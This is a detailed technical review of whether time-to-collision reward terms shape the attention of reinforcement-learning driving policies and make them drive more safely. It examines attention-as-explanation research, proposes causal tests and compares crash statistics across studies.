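The comfort term, one of two that the complete reward adds alongside TTC, could plausibly raise calm-phase attention by itself. A policy that attends to a slow vehicle early can brake gently and keep its comfort reward. The TTC term is supposed to encourage the same behaviour, but the comfort term applies at every step, not only when TTC is low.

The penalty for leaving the route may also have differed. If Charraut and colleagues trained the minimal policy with the penalty of 0.6 that they report, rather than the 0.2 stated in the attention study, the policy had a stronger incentive to stay on the route, which could explain why it gave the route twice as much attention. Neighbours would then get less attention even if they mattered just as much to its decisions. The study concludes that attention to the route follows the amount of navigation reward.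 But it describes the complete and minimal policies as having identical navigation terms, so the twofold difference between them needs another explanation.

The study measures attention in one trained network per reward. Training results depend partly on chance, through the initial weights, the order of the scenes and the actions the policy happens to try. When Charraut and colleagues repeated training under the minimal reward with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the distance covered was about 3 percentage points with one choice of road input and 15 with another. Attention may also vary between runs, but with one network per reward we can't tell by how much. Analyzing more scenes would describe these networks more precisely but wouldn't show whether other networks trained with the same rewards behave alike.

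Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that only the reward can explain the differences between their policies, because the policies share an architecture, training data and even the initial random seed, 42. But a shared seed at best gives two networks the same starting point. Once their weights differ slightly, the networks drive differently and collect different experience, which makes their weights differ more. The comparison therefore can't separate the reward's effect from differences that chance would have produced anyway.

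The complete policy also came from a different team than the other two, so details of the training may differ, and such details can strongly affect attention. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained networks to play the video game Breakout with several algorithms. They measured attention by tracing the network's output back to the parts of the picture that contributed to it, not by reading attention weights. Networks trained with QR-DQN devoted about 60% of this attention to the bricks, while networks trained with PPO devoted about 20%, even though the reward was the same and both reached similar scores. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which some algorithms learn.

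Finally, each policy drove its own car, so after the first moments the policies faced neighbours at different distances and speeds. Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that the gap is not a controlled comparison of responses to identical inputs. Elsewhere, however, they contradict this caveat by describing the opposite correlations as different strategies on identical inputs. They also note that the ten scenes without a positive gap need further study.

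Both policies should receive the same inputs at the moment they take control, after the recorded first second. The study reports that the gap is already present then, and its plots of three selected scenes illustrate it. This is better evidence than the comparison of calm phases, because differences in how the two policies drive can't explain the gap. Comparing the policies at this first time step in all 50 scenes, or in thousands, would be simple and would remove this confound, though not the others.

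### The missing experiment

To isolate the TTC term, one would train some policies on the minimal reward and others on that reward plus the TTC term, with several seeds for each and everything else equal. Beylier and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with the video game Pong, using versions that had two balls. In one version, the second ball had no effect on the reward. In the other, the player also earned points by hitting the second ball with the paddle. Both versions looked the same on screen, so only the reward differed.

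The researchers trained 50 networks on each version and measured every network's attention on the same set of game pictures. Networks that earned nothing from the second ball attended mainly to the first, and networks that earned points from the second ball shifted their attention to it. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation), the two groups scored 0.97. Three other methods of measuring attention gave the same pattern. In trials where a player could reach only one of the balls, the networks mostly went for the one they attended to more.

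The Pong result makes it quite plausible that a reward term can change what a driving network attends to, but it does not carry over directly. The extra reward in Pong made an otherwise worthless object valuable, whereas neighbours in driving already matter because of the collision penalty. The TTC term only makes them matter sooner and more often.

The driving version would need fewer networks than the Pong study. With one network per reward, no statistical test of the reward's effect is possible. With three, even a perfect separation between the groups would arise by chance one time in ten, with four one time in 35, and with five one time in 126. Five seeds per reward would therefore be a reasonable minimum.

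The experiment would take little compute. Charraut and colleagues report that a training run takes 12 to 48 hours on one mid-range graphics processor, so ten runs would take 5 to 20 days on a single processor. Testing all eight combinations of the TTC, comfort and speed terms, again with five seeds each, would take 40 runs. It would also show whether the terms interact, for instance whether comfort and TTC together encourage early braking more than either does alone.

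The comparison should then use the same recorded situations for all networks, include every scene, and report the shares of attention for all five categories. If the TTC term draws attention to neighbours specifically, their share should grow relative to the road, the traffic lights and the route. Repeating the training with several weights on the TTC term would also help check the result, because a real effect should normally grow with the weight.

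No replication or follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Benabdelouahad and colleagues propose investigating the scenes with opposite correlations and extending the analysis to other encoders and driving domains. A more urgent check may need no new training, because Charraut and colleagues already trained three networks with the basic reward and three with the minimal one. If those networks still exist, measuring the attention shares of all six would show how much attention varies when only the seed changes, and whether a gap of 1.4 percentage points is more than chance.

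## Does more attention to a neighbour mean that the policy uses it?

Even if repeated training runs confirmed that a TTC term raises attention to neighbours, the extra attention might not affect the driving. Benabdelouahad and colleagues claim only that the reward shapes where attention goes, and they grant that the attention weights may not reflect what causes the network's output. But they also recommend using attention to check whether a reward has taught a policy to monitor traffic. The link between attention and output matters for that check, because monitoring is useful only if it affects the policy's decisions.

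### How a neighbour can receive attention without affecting the action

Written out, the weighted average that an attention layer passes on is:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

Here α is a token's attention weight and v is its content, a list of numbers that the layer computes from the token. Even a large weight passes on very little if the numbers in v are close to zero. Large numbers can also be lost, if later layers don't respond to that particular combination of them. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites separate corrections for these two problems, by Kobayashi and colleagues and by Brunner and colleagues.

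In an invented example of the effect, three policies each have one attention layer and three inputs: a van, the road and the route. An input's "pull" is the acceleration, in m/s², that the policy would choose if that input had all the attention. The actual acceleration is the sum of the three pulls, each multiplied by its input's attention weight. In the last column, the van is removed and the other two weights are scaled up in proportion so that they still sum to one.

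| Policy | Van: weight × pull | Road | Route | Acceleration | Acceleration without the van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% × (−8) | 55% × 0 | 40% × 2 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| B | 10% × (−4) | 50% × 0 | 40% × 2 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| C | 10% × 0 | 70% × 0 | 20% × 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

All three policies choose the same acceleration, although B and C give the van twice as much attention as A does. The van has about the same influence in B as in A, because its pull in B is half as strong. It has almost no influence in C, where the change of 0.04 arises only because removing the van frees some attention for the route.

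Attention weights must sum to one, so some tokens may receive attention mainly because they absorb the surplus. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) describes a driving model that attends strongly to the sky in its camera image. Masking the top third of the image moved the attention to lane markings, vehicles and signs. The paper interprets the sky as partly a sink and partly a place where the network stores information about the whole scene, and does not take its weight as evidence that the sky guides the driving.

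In networks with several attention layers, information also mixes between tokens. By the fifth layer, the token that first represented the van may mostly contain information about the route. V-Max avoids part of this problem because Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured the first cross-attention layer, where the neighbours' tokens have not yet mixed with the others. But that layer's 16 output vectors then pass through four self-attention layers, any of which can amplify or drop the information in them.

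In this design, a large attention weight does not guarantee that the policy uses a neighbour, but very small weights are more informative. Information about a neighbour can reach the decision only through cross-attention, so weights near zero in every query and head limit the neighbour's influence unless its value vector is unusually large.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute began with networks that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Most of these networks were recurrent, meaning they read the words in sequence, so each word's internal features also reflected the words around it. An attention layer then weighted the words.

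The first experiment compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how sharply the output responds to a small change in the word's input, and how much deleting the word changed the output. For film reviews, the weights' average rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with the deletions. In simpler networks that process each word separately, the correlation with the gradients was about 0.65. V-Max resembles these simpler networks up to its first attention layer, which is some reason to expect its weights to track importance more closely.

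Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights among the words and left everything else fixed. Often the output barely changed, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network had attended to "waste", but an alternative set of weights emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction. There were exceptions, such as recognising diabetes from hospital records. The positive cases there depended on a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

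Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed them separately for each text, whereas a real network computes its weights with a component that it trained together with the rest. The existence of a second set of weights that gives the same answer also does not make the first set meaningless. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

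- They fixed all weights to be equal. On two news tasks this hardly reduced accuracy, so there was little for attention to explain.
- They retrained the network with eight random seeds. On the negative diabetes cases, attention already differed widely between seeds, which made the alternative weights look less remarkable.
- They gave the learned weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.75 with these weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.40 with equal weights, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights therefore contained real information about which words matter.
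- They trained whole networks to match the original predictions while attending differently. This worked, although the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On three of four tasks, the new weights were poor guides for the simple network.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on what an explanation is for. Attention may offer a plausible explanation of a decision, but their fourth test gives reason to doubt that it offers the one faithful explanation of how the network reached it. An engineer who asks whether a car takes a cyclist into account needs a faithful explanation. The test also bears directly on the V-Max comparison, because it shows that two networks can attend quite differently and still produce nearly the same outputs.

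### Saliency maps in reinforcement learning

The same doubts apply to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a network. Researchers usually make them by altering pixels or calculating gradients. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers on reinforcement learning had based on such maps. Forty of the claims explained why the policy behaved as it did, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

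Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game itself, so that the altered images remained realistic:

- In Breakout, the map highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggested that the policy aims for tunnels. They shifted the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact, and the highlighting did not follow reliably.
- In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the score made the policy play worse, to different degrees, but the highlighting stayed much the same whatever they did to it.
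- Also in Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more strongly. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation with distance, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

The third case is worryingly similar to driving. After watching many episodes, the researchers thought they saw a pattern that anyone would expect of a sensible policy, but it did not exist.

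### Attention in driving networks

*Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (Leurent and Mercat, 2019) reports a similar pattern for cars. The policy crosses a busy simulated intersection by choosing at each step to speed up, slow down or do neither. Its reward is 1 for driving at top speed and −5 for a collision, with no TTC term. In the paper's pictures of the attention weights, one attention head attended to vehicles from the left and the other to those in front and to the right. Both seemed to give more weight to vehicles on a collision course, and the weight tended to grow as a vehicle approached.

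If these pictures are representative, a collision penalty and a suitable architecture are enough to produce attention that looks like threat monitoring. However, Leurent and Mercat measured only the driving across their 120 training runs, and they judged attention by eye. In one scene, the car waited while attending to a vehicle whose destination was unclear. When that vehicle began to turn away, the attention dropped and the car set off at once. The drop in attention may have caused the car to set off, or the vehicle's new heading may have caused both the drop and the car's move.

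Before the dispute began, Kim and Canny (2017) had tested whether the areas a driving network attends to affect its steering. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, they trained a network to steer from camera images, grouped the areas it attended to into patches, and masked the patches one at a time. In two sets of recordings, 62% and 58% of the patches had no real effect on the steering.

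The largest test is Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's *Attention Is Not Relevance* (November 2026). They tested PlanT 2.0, the planner that ignored a large warning sign when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones behind it, by deleting objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes. An object counted as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or moved the planned path by more than 1.5 m on average. They then added up the attention each object received across the network and flagged the objects whose totals stood out.

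| Scene | Relevant objects found, if there was one | Relevant objects found, if there were two | Flagged objects that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98% | No such scenes | 28% |
| Straight road, several lanes | 91% | 49% | 25% |
| Intersection, one lane each way | 86% | 48% | 52% |
| Intersection, several lanes | 85% | 48% | 51% |

The first two columns of percentages use a lenient cut-off for flagging. The last uses a strict one and covers scenes in which the method flagged a single object, so no single setting achieved both sets of figures. Attention usually picked out a relevant object when there was only one, but it missed about half of the relevant objects when there were two. Many flagged objects made little difference to the plan. In one example, the network attended to the car directly ahead, which was leaving the intersection, and not to the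 car crossing its path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that the network learned to do this from the rule-based driver it imitated, which sets its speed by the vehicle ahead.

The strict definition of relevance makes attention look somewhat worse than it is. Listing the objects in a different order could change the planned speed by almost 2 m/s, so smaller effects had to count as noise. An object that really slowed the car by 1.5 m/s would be counted as irrelevant. Earlier work on the first version of PlanT was more favourable to attention. It gave a rule-based planner only the object with the most attention and checked whether that planner avoided collisions. This test shows whether attention picks out dangerous objects, but not whether PlanT itself responds to them.

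### How to test a policy trained with a TTC term

Benabdelouahad and colleagues ran no causal test of this kind, but most of the following tests would work on the networks they already have.

**Deleting or moving a neighbour.** For a V-Max policy, this test would have four steps:

1. Feed a recorded observation to the policy and note its average acceleration and steering. Soft Actor-Critic samples actions at random during training, so a single sample would add noise.
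2. Remove one neighbour from all five moments of its history, and mark its place as empty in the way the simulator does when there are few vehicles.
3. Feed in the edited observation and note how the action changes.
4. Repeat this for every neighbour in many scenes, and compare the changes with those from harmless edits, such as reordering the neighbours.

Changing how a neighbour moves can reveal what the policy responds to. A van 30 m ahead has a TTC of 6 seconds at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 1.5 seconds at 20 m/s. If changing only the van's speed, and its earlier positions to match, makes the policy brake, the policy is using motion and not just distance.

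Deleting neighbours one at a time can miss one that matters. If two stopped cars block the lane, one behind the other, deleting either may change little because the policy still has to stop for the other. Deleting both would show the effect. An edited scene can also be so unlike the training data that the policy's response is weak evidence of how it normally drives.

The test is useful for checking the supposed vigilance in calm moments. Unlike a human driver, who remembers a car they were watching a few seconds earlier, the V-Max policy computes each action from the current observation and its short history. Its attention in a calm moment can therefore affect the driving only through the action at that moment. If deleting the neighbour leaves that action unchanged, the extra attention did not affect the driving at that moment. It might still be a sign that the network would respond sooner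 once the neighbour became dangerous, which one could check by making the neighbour brake suddenly and counting the steps until each policy reacts.

The deletion test is most useful when policies trained with and without the TTC term receive identical observations. If the term makes a policy use its neighbours more, deleting a neighbour should change its actions more. Some of the scenes should come from the policies' own drives, because human drivers in recorded data rarely come close to a collision. The comparison also needs repeated training runs and rewards that differ only in the TTC term.

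The gradient of the acceleration with respect to a neighbour's speed is easy to compute, but it describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the policy is braking as hard as it can because of a van, the gradient for the van's speed may still be zero. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, then multiplying the average for each variable by that variable's change from the baseline. The results for all variables add up to the difference between the policy's outputs for the baseline and real inputs.

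The choice of baseline matters, however, because setting a neighbour's coordinates to zero can place it on top of the ego vehicle instead of removing it. In a later replication of Leurent and Mercat's agent, again without a TTC term, integrated gradients attributed the agent's output mainly to other vehicles' presence, position and heading. Speed, which a network needs to work out TTC, did not stand out. The attention maps could not provide this breakdown by feature, but an average over 30 episodes may hide a few moments when speed was decisive.

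One can also raise the attention to a vehicle directly and see whether the plan changes. Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen tested this on Alpamayo-R1, a large model that plans from camera images, in *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026). They added a fixed amount to the pre-softmax scores of the image patches showing a vehicle ahead. Adding 4, their maximum, multiplies the ratio of attention on those patches to attention on everything else by e⁴, or about 55, which would raise a share of 5% to 74%.

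Across 50 lane-change scenes, the maximum edit in the last eight layers moved the planned path by 17 cm on average. Adding 0.5 moved it by less than 1 cm in the median scene. In a test on five scenes, editing all 36 layers moved the path by 68 cm. The path tended to shift towards the vehicle, so more attention does not necessarily mean more clearance. Prasad and colleagues caution that they did not apply the same edit to background patches, so the model may have responded to the disturbance rather than to the vehicle. They also examined only planned paths, not actual driving.

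For V-Max, adding about 0.3 to the neighbours' attention scores would raise their share of attention from the minimal policy's average to the complete policy's. If this edit hardly changed the minimal policy's actions, the gap in attention would not by itself explain any difference in driving. The complete policy may also have learned to encode different information in its neighbour tokens, which the edit would not reproduce.

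One could train a linear probe, like those of Jeon and colleagues, to predict TTC from the 16 vectors after the self-attention layers, and test it on new scenes. The probe should be linear because a more powerful one could itself calculate TTC from positions and speeds that the network had only passed along. The linear probe should also outperform a probe on an untrained network and one given only the distance to the neighbour.

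A successful probe would show that the network represents TTC, but not that the policy uses it. One could test whether it does by shifting the hidden state along the probe's TTC direction until the probe's prediction falls from 6 seconds to 1.5, then checking whether the policy brakes. With V-Max, one could measure the acceleration and steering directly, without the second probe that Jeon and colleagues needed to read the plan.

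## Do policies trained with the term drive more safely?

Policies trained with a TTC term probably drive somewhat more safely, but the evidence is thin. Nobody seems to have published crash counts for otherwise identical policies trained with and without the term, several times each. The nearest comparisons mostly favour the term, or a broader risk term that includes it. The exceptions are the policies from the attention study, which show no clear difference on a large test set and a worrying difference on a small one.

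### Crash counts in the attention study

Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of test scenarios that a policy completes without a violation. Accuracy averaged 97.26% over three training runs with the minimal reward and 97.44% over three with the complete reward, which includes the TTC term. The gap of 0.18 percentage points is about half the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.34 points for the minimal reward and 0.37 for the complete one.

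The term may still have an effect. With three runs per reward, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is about −0.6 to +1.0 points, so the complete reward could have cut failures by a third or raised them by almost a quarter. Accuracy also combines three kinds of failure, so a policy could collide less often and leave the road more often without changing the total.

In the 50 scenes used for the attention analysis, however, the complete policy ended eight early by colliding or leaving the road, and the minimal policy reportedly ended none. If both policies were equally likely to fail, the probability that all eight failures came from the same policy would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. The study does not explain this result, which comes from one trained network per reward.

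The eight failures in 50 scenes are hard to reconcile with the policy's 97.44% accuracy. At that accuracy, a policy should fail in one or two of 50 randomly chosen scenes, and the chance of eight or more failures is about one in 26,000. The basic policy crashed in two of its three scenes despite its 96.73% accuracy. The scenes may have been unusually hard, or the team may have run this test differently from the one that produced the accuracy figures.

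The reported number of time steps also casts doubt on the minimal policy's perfect record. Fifty full-length scenes of 80 steps would give 4,000 steps. The complete policy has 3,676, so its eight early endings would have removed about 40 steps each, which is plausible. The minimal policy has only 3,718 steps, although reportedly none of its scenes ended early. At 40 steps each, the 282 missing steps would correspond to about seven early endings.

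Some recordings might instead have been shorter than 80 steps. In that case, the eight failures shortened the complete policy's episodes by only 42 steps in total compared with the minimal policy's, so on average they came about half a second before the end of the scene, which is possible but odd. A list of when and why each episode ended would resolve the question. Without one, the count of eight failures to none is a reason to check the complete policy, but only weak evidence that the TTC term made it worse.

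### The closest comparisons

Three other comparisons come closer to isolating a TTC term or at least report more about the driving. Two are from papers already discussed, by Distelzweig and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues. The third is from *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025), which added a risk term to the reward of a policy that drives through intersections. The table ranks all four comparisons by how well they isolate the TTC term. Arrows run from the version without the term to the version with it.

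| Comparison | What changes | Simulator and algorithm | Training runs | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distelzweig and colleagues | The TTC threshold, in a network that is already trained | PufferDrive, PPO | One network | 4.8% → 3.7%, at fault | Mean speed 9.7 → 9.0 m/s |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | A risk term that uses TTC only for crossing vehicles | CARLA, DQN | No repeats reported | 36–63% → 20–39% | 52–72% → 63–79% of the route |
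| Benabdelouahad and colleagues | TTC, comfort and speed-limit terms, and the team that trained the policy | V-Max, Soft Actor-Critic | Three per reward | All failures: 2.7% → 2.6% | Not reported |
| Tang and colleagues | Two TTC terms and a steering term | CARLA, a learned world model | No repeats reported | Not reported | 11–30% → 35–63% of the episode completed |

Distelzweig and colleagues changed only the TTC setting, but they did so in a single network trained with TTC penalties, so they did not compare policies trained with and without the term. Abouelazm and colleagues trained a separate policy for each reward, but TTC is only one part of the term they added, so their results don't isolate its effect.

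### Switching off the penalty in a trained network

Distelzweig and colleagues trained a network that takes its reward settings as inputs, so they could vary one setting at a time and see how the driving changed. They started from the "normal" profile, which has a TTC threshold of 3 seconds, and tested it in 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction. The other vehicles followed the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

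When the TTC penalty was switched off by setting its threshold to zero, at-fault collisions rose from 3.7% to 4.8% of scenes (about 37 to 48 scenes). Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth of its original value had almost the same effect, an increase of 1.2 percentage points.

If we treat the two sets of results as independent samples, a difference of 11 crashes could easily be chance (p is about 0.2). But both versions drove the same scenes, which removes much of the noise. The 1.1-point difference in collision rate also stands out because changes to the comfort, lane-alignment and lane-centring settings moved the rate by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. A paired test would be more informative, but it requires the outcome of each scene.

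The car also drove 0.74 m/s (about 8%) faster without the penalty. Higher speed alone probably does not explain the extra crashes, since removing the comfort term raised the speed slightly more, by 0.84 m/s, but added only 0.2 points to the collision rate.

This test can't show what the network would have learned without TTC penalties. During training, the threshold varied between 0 and 10 seconds, which strongly encouraged the network to track closing speeds. It keeps the features it learned for this when the threshold is set to zero. If a TTC term helps mainly by teaching the network to represent its neighbours, this comparison understates the benefit. Thresholds near zero were also rare in training, with only one in ten below 1 second.

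The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary traffic either, because the selection of the 1,000 scenes gave extra weight to recordings in which the human driver's TTC fell below 3 seconds. Such a penalty can make the most difference in those scenes.

A higher threshold did not clearly reduce collisions further. The normal profile, with a threshold of 3 seconds, and the cautious profile, with 8 seconds, had similarly low collision rates. The profiles differ in other settings too, so this is only weak evidence that the benefit levels off. The same paper compares policies trained with a "simple" and a "complex" reward, but the TTC penalty is switched off in both.

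### A risk term for intersections

Abouelazm and colleagues wanted a reward that penalises the risky moments before a collision as well as the collision itself. They sort the reward into levels, and each lower level counts a quarter as much as the one above:

- Progress earns up to 1 point per step, in proportion to speed, with the maximum at 6 m/s.
- Driving style, with a weight of 0.25, covers closeness to a desired speed of 4 m/s and to the lane centre.
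- Comfort, with a weight of about 0.06, covers acceleration, jerk and steering.
- Risk has the same priority as progress and subtracts up to 1 point per step.

The agent loses another point for breaking a traffic rule. It earns up to 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 50 for leaving the road, and loses between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on the car's speed.

The risk term has two halves, each worth up to 0.5 points. The geometric half penalises the car for coming within a fixed distance of something, about 2 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways. The dynamic half uses a clearance that depends on how the car and the other object are moving. When several neighbours pose a risk, only the most dangerous one counts.

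For vehicles travelling in the same or opposite direction and for fixed obstacles, the dynamic clearance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). With the paper's values, a car travelling at 4 m/s needs about 5.7 m of clearance to a stationary obstacle, 4.7 m to a car ahead at the same speed, and 11.4 m to an oncoming car at the same speed. The term therefore penalises tailgating, which a TTC term does not. An ellipse-shaped function converts distance into a penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is 1 at contact and about 0.06 at the required clearance.

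TTC comes in only when the other vehicle is crossing. The paper treats both vehicles as circles, calculates when they would touch, and applies:

penalty = −log₁₀(TTC / 7), limited to between 0 and 1

The penalty starts at a TTC of 7 seconds, rises to 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 0.7 at 1.4 seconds, and stays at its maximum at 0.7 seconds and below. After weighting, this half of the term alone reduces the reward by 0.35 points per step when a crossing vehicle is 1.4 seconds away. A car driving at the desired 4 m/s receives 0.67 for progress, so the penalty cancels about half of that. In the attention study, the TTC penalty at 1.4 seconds is 0.013, compared with a progress reward of 0.2.

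The printed formulas leave some details uncertain. The text describes a worst case in which crossing vehicles accelerate towards each other, but the equation assumes constant velocities. The ellipse function, as printed, also gives almost no penalty for a car directly ahead, because it squares a negative sideways distance that it should treat as zero. The code presumably handles this correctly, since otherwise the RSS part would have had very little effect when one car was simply following another.

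The policy receives a camera image and a laser scan, and chooses a target speed and a position in the lane. A conventional planner then works out the path. Abouelazm and colleagues trained the policy at seven CARLA intersections without traffic lights and tested it at three others. They used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each available action. The table compares the full reward with one that lacks only the risk term. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

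| Density | Collision | Left the road | Reached the goal | Route covered | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% | 72% → 79% | 3.3 → 3.5 m/s |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% | 60% → 71% | 3.1 → 3.1 m/s |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% | 52% → 63% | 2.9 → 2.8 m/s |

The paper's summary gives the average drop in collisions as 21%, meaning 21 percentage points, or about 42% in relative terms. The policy's average speed barely changed and it covered more of the route, so it did not avoid collisions by driving very slowly.

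However, some of the avoided collisions turned into road departures. The combined rate of collisions and road departures fell from 35.7% to 26.9% in the lightest traffic and from 62.7% to 51.6% in the densest. Between 38% and 54% of the reduction in collisions was therefore offset by additional road departures. Leaving the road also ends the episode, so the car can't hit anything later.

A third policy was trained only on progress and traffic rules. Adding the style and comfort terms to its reward almost eliminated road departures and lowered collisions in light traffic from 42.5% to 35.5%. In the densest traffic, however, collisions barely changed, at 61.9% without those terms and 62.7% with them. Only the risk term substantially reduced collisions there.

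This is the strongest evidence that a dense penalty for risky situations can make a trained policy crash less. The drop in crashes is large, and it appears at all three densities and at unfamiliar intersections. But the paper does not report repeated training runs, so part of the gap could be due to chance. It also does not test the TTC part separately. That part may account for much of the drop, since crossing vehicles are the main hazard at an intersection, but confirming this would require testing a version with only the TTC part.

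We also can't assume that the risk term would help better policies as much. Even with the term, these policies collided in at least a fifth of their episodes, while V-Max policies collide in about 2%. A strong policy has fewer avoidable crashes than a weak one, and its remaining crashes may have causes that a risk term does not address.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

Tang and colleagues added what they call safety constraints to the reward: a penalty for low TTC ahead, another for low TTC to the side, and a term for smooth steering. They trained the policy on one CARLA map, Town03, and tested it on that map and three others.

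| Test | Episode completed | Off-road rate | Average safe driving distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town03, random routes | 24% → 38% | 21% → 6% | 72 → 80 m |
| Town03, roundabout | 11% → 35% | 18% → 4% | 46 → 50 m |
| Town04 | 16% → 49% | 31% → 0% | 220 → 91 m |
| Town05 | 23% → 39% | 12% → 0% | 123 → 50 m |
| Town06 | 30% → 63% | 17% → 0% | 144 → 195 m |

The policy completed more of the episode in every town and left the road less often. Smoother steering could explain the drop in road departures at least as well as the TTC term. Safe driving distance, the measure here most closely related to collisions, more than halved in two of the three unfamiliar towns. Tang and colleagues conclude that the constraints improve safety, but their results are mixed.

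The constraints seemed to speed up learning. With them, training reached an average safe distance of 50 m after 12 hours instead of 21, and 100 m after 40 hours instead of 65. Training without them never reached 200 m within the 250-hour limit. This fits the idea that dense penalties give the learner useful early feedback, though again the three terms changed together.

Selim and colleagues also included TTC in their reward but did not train a version without it. Their closest comparison is between imitating recorded drivers alone and adding reinforcement learning with the full reward. On three sets of nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, adding reinforcement learning raised the driving score by 0.3 to 1.9 points. With traffic that replayed its recorded movements, the change ranged from −1.2 to +0.3 points. Because all the reward terms were introduced at once, we can learn almost nothing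 about the effect of TTC from these small differences.

Car-following research used TTC rewards earlier. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues published a speed controller whose reward included the logarithm of TTC, and several later papers adopted the same form. One of them, *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), applies the penalty when TTC is below 4 seconds. According to the paper, the car can still crash despite this penalty, particularly early in training, so the reward includes a separate collision penalty of 50, chosen by trying different weights. Car following is the easiest case for TTC, so success there would be weak evidence that the term helps with crossing traffic.

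Other studies remove components that concern nearby road users but are not TTC terms. *RAD* (2025) trains a policy in photorealistic reconstructions of real streets. Dropping its reward term for collisions with moving road users raised the collision ratio from 0.089 to 0.238, about the same as the 0.229 of a policy trained only by imitation. So a plain collision penalty can make a large difference. But a TTC term is normally added to a reward that already has a collision penalty, so its effect should be smaller.

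*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a collision rate of 6.0% in the last 200 training episodes in the traffic simulator SUMO. Removing the component that models other drivers' responses raised the collision rate by 5 points, and removing a safety constraint raised it by 3.5. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a component that corrects risky actions directly, rather than through the reward, lowered collisions at intersections by 2.0 to 3.2 points over three training runs. These results make it more plausible that accounting for risk improves safety in general, but they are not evidence that a TTC penalty does.

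### Why a better TTC score is weak evidence

A policy trained with a TTC term is rewarded for keeping TTC high, so an increase in TTC mainly shows that training worked. The car may have become safer, or it may only have learned to score better on this measure.

If the reward and the test both use a limit of 0.95 seconds, a policy that raises its lowest TTC from 0.9 to 1.0 seconds will pass the test, although it is hardly any safer. A policy could also improve its TTC score by taking risks that TTC does not measure, such as following closely at a matched speed. If the reward and the test share a faulty formula, the test will miss the same dangers that the policy never learned to avoid.

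Planners that avoid collisions about equally well can have very different TTC scores. Distelzweig and colleagues tested two planners on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes. The rule-based planner PDM scored 91 out of 100 for avoiding collisions and 90 for TTC. A policy trained by PPO scored 90 for avoiding collisions but only 65 for TTC. On the easier Val14 scenes, the same kind of policy scored lower than PDM on both measures, 91 to 98 for avoiding collisions and 63 to 94 for TTC. A low TTC score can therefore be a warning of crashes, but it is a poor guide to how many.

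In two comparisons of motorway driving by Shu and colleagues, the policy with the higher TTC score was less successful. In light traffic, a baseline policy had an average TTC score of 33 and completed 94 of 100 drives, while their own policy scored 2.5 and completed all 100. They attribute the baseline's high score to passively following the car ahead and rarely changing lanes. On a four-lane road, training their policy with a simplified reward lowered its success rate from 97.5% to 92.5% but raised its TTC score from 9.7 to 11.7.

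TTC is better evidence of safe driving when the reward does not contain it. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes further training for a driving model that takes in images and language. The reward has one term for collisions and another for staying close to an expert's path, and the paper uses average TTC only for evaluation. Removing the collision term clearly lowered TTC, and removing the expert-path term lowered it less. Since the reward did not include TTC, the change probably reflects a real difference in how the policy drives around others. The result also shows that a reward can improve TTC without a TTC term.

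### Outcomes that would count

Crashes are the most direct independent measure of safety, preferably with at-fault crashes counted separately. Evaluations should report crashes alongside road departures and route completion, because a policy can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another.

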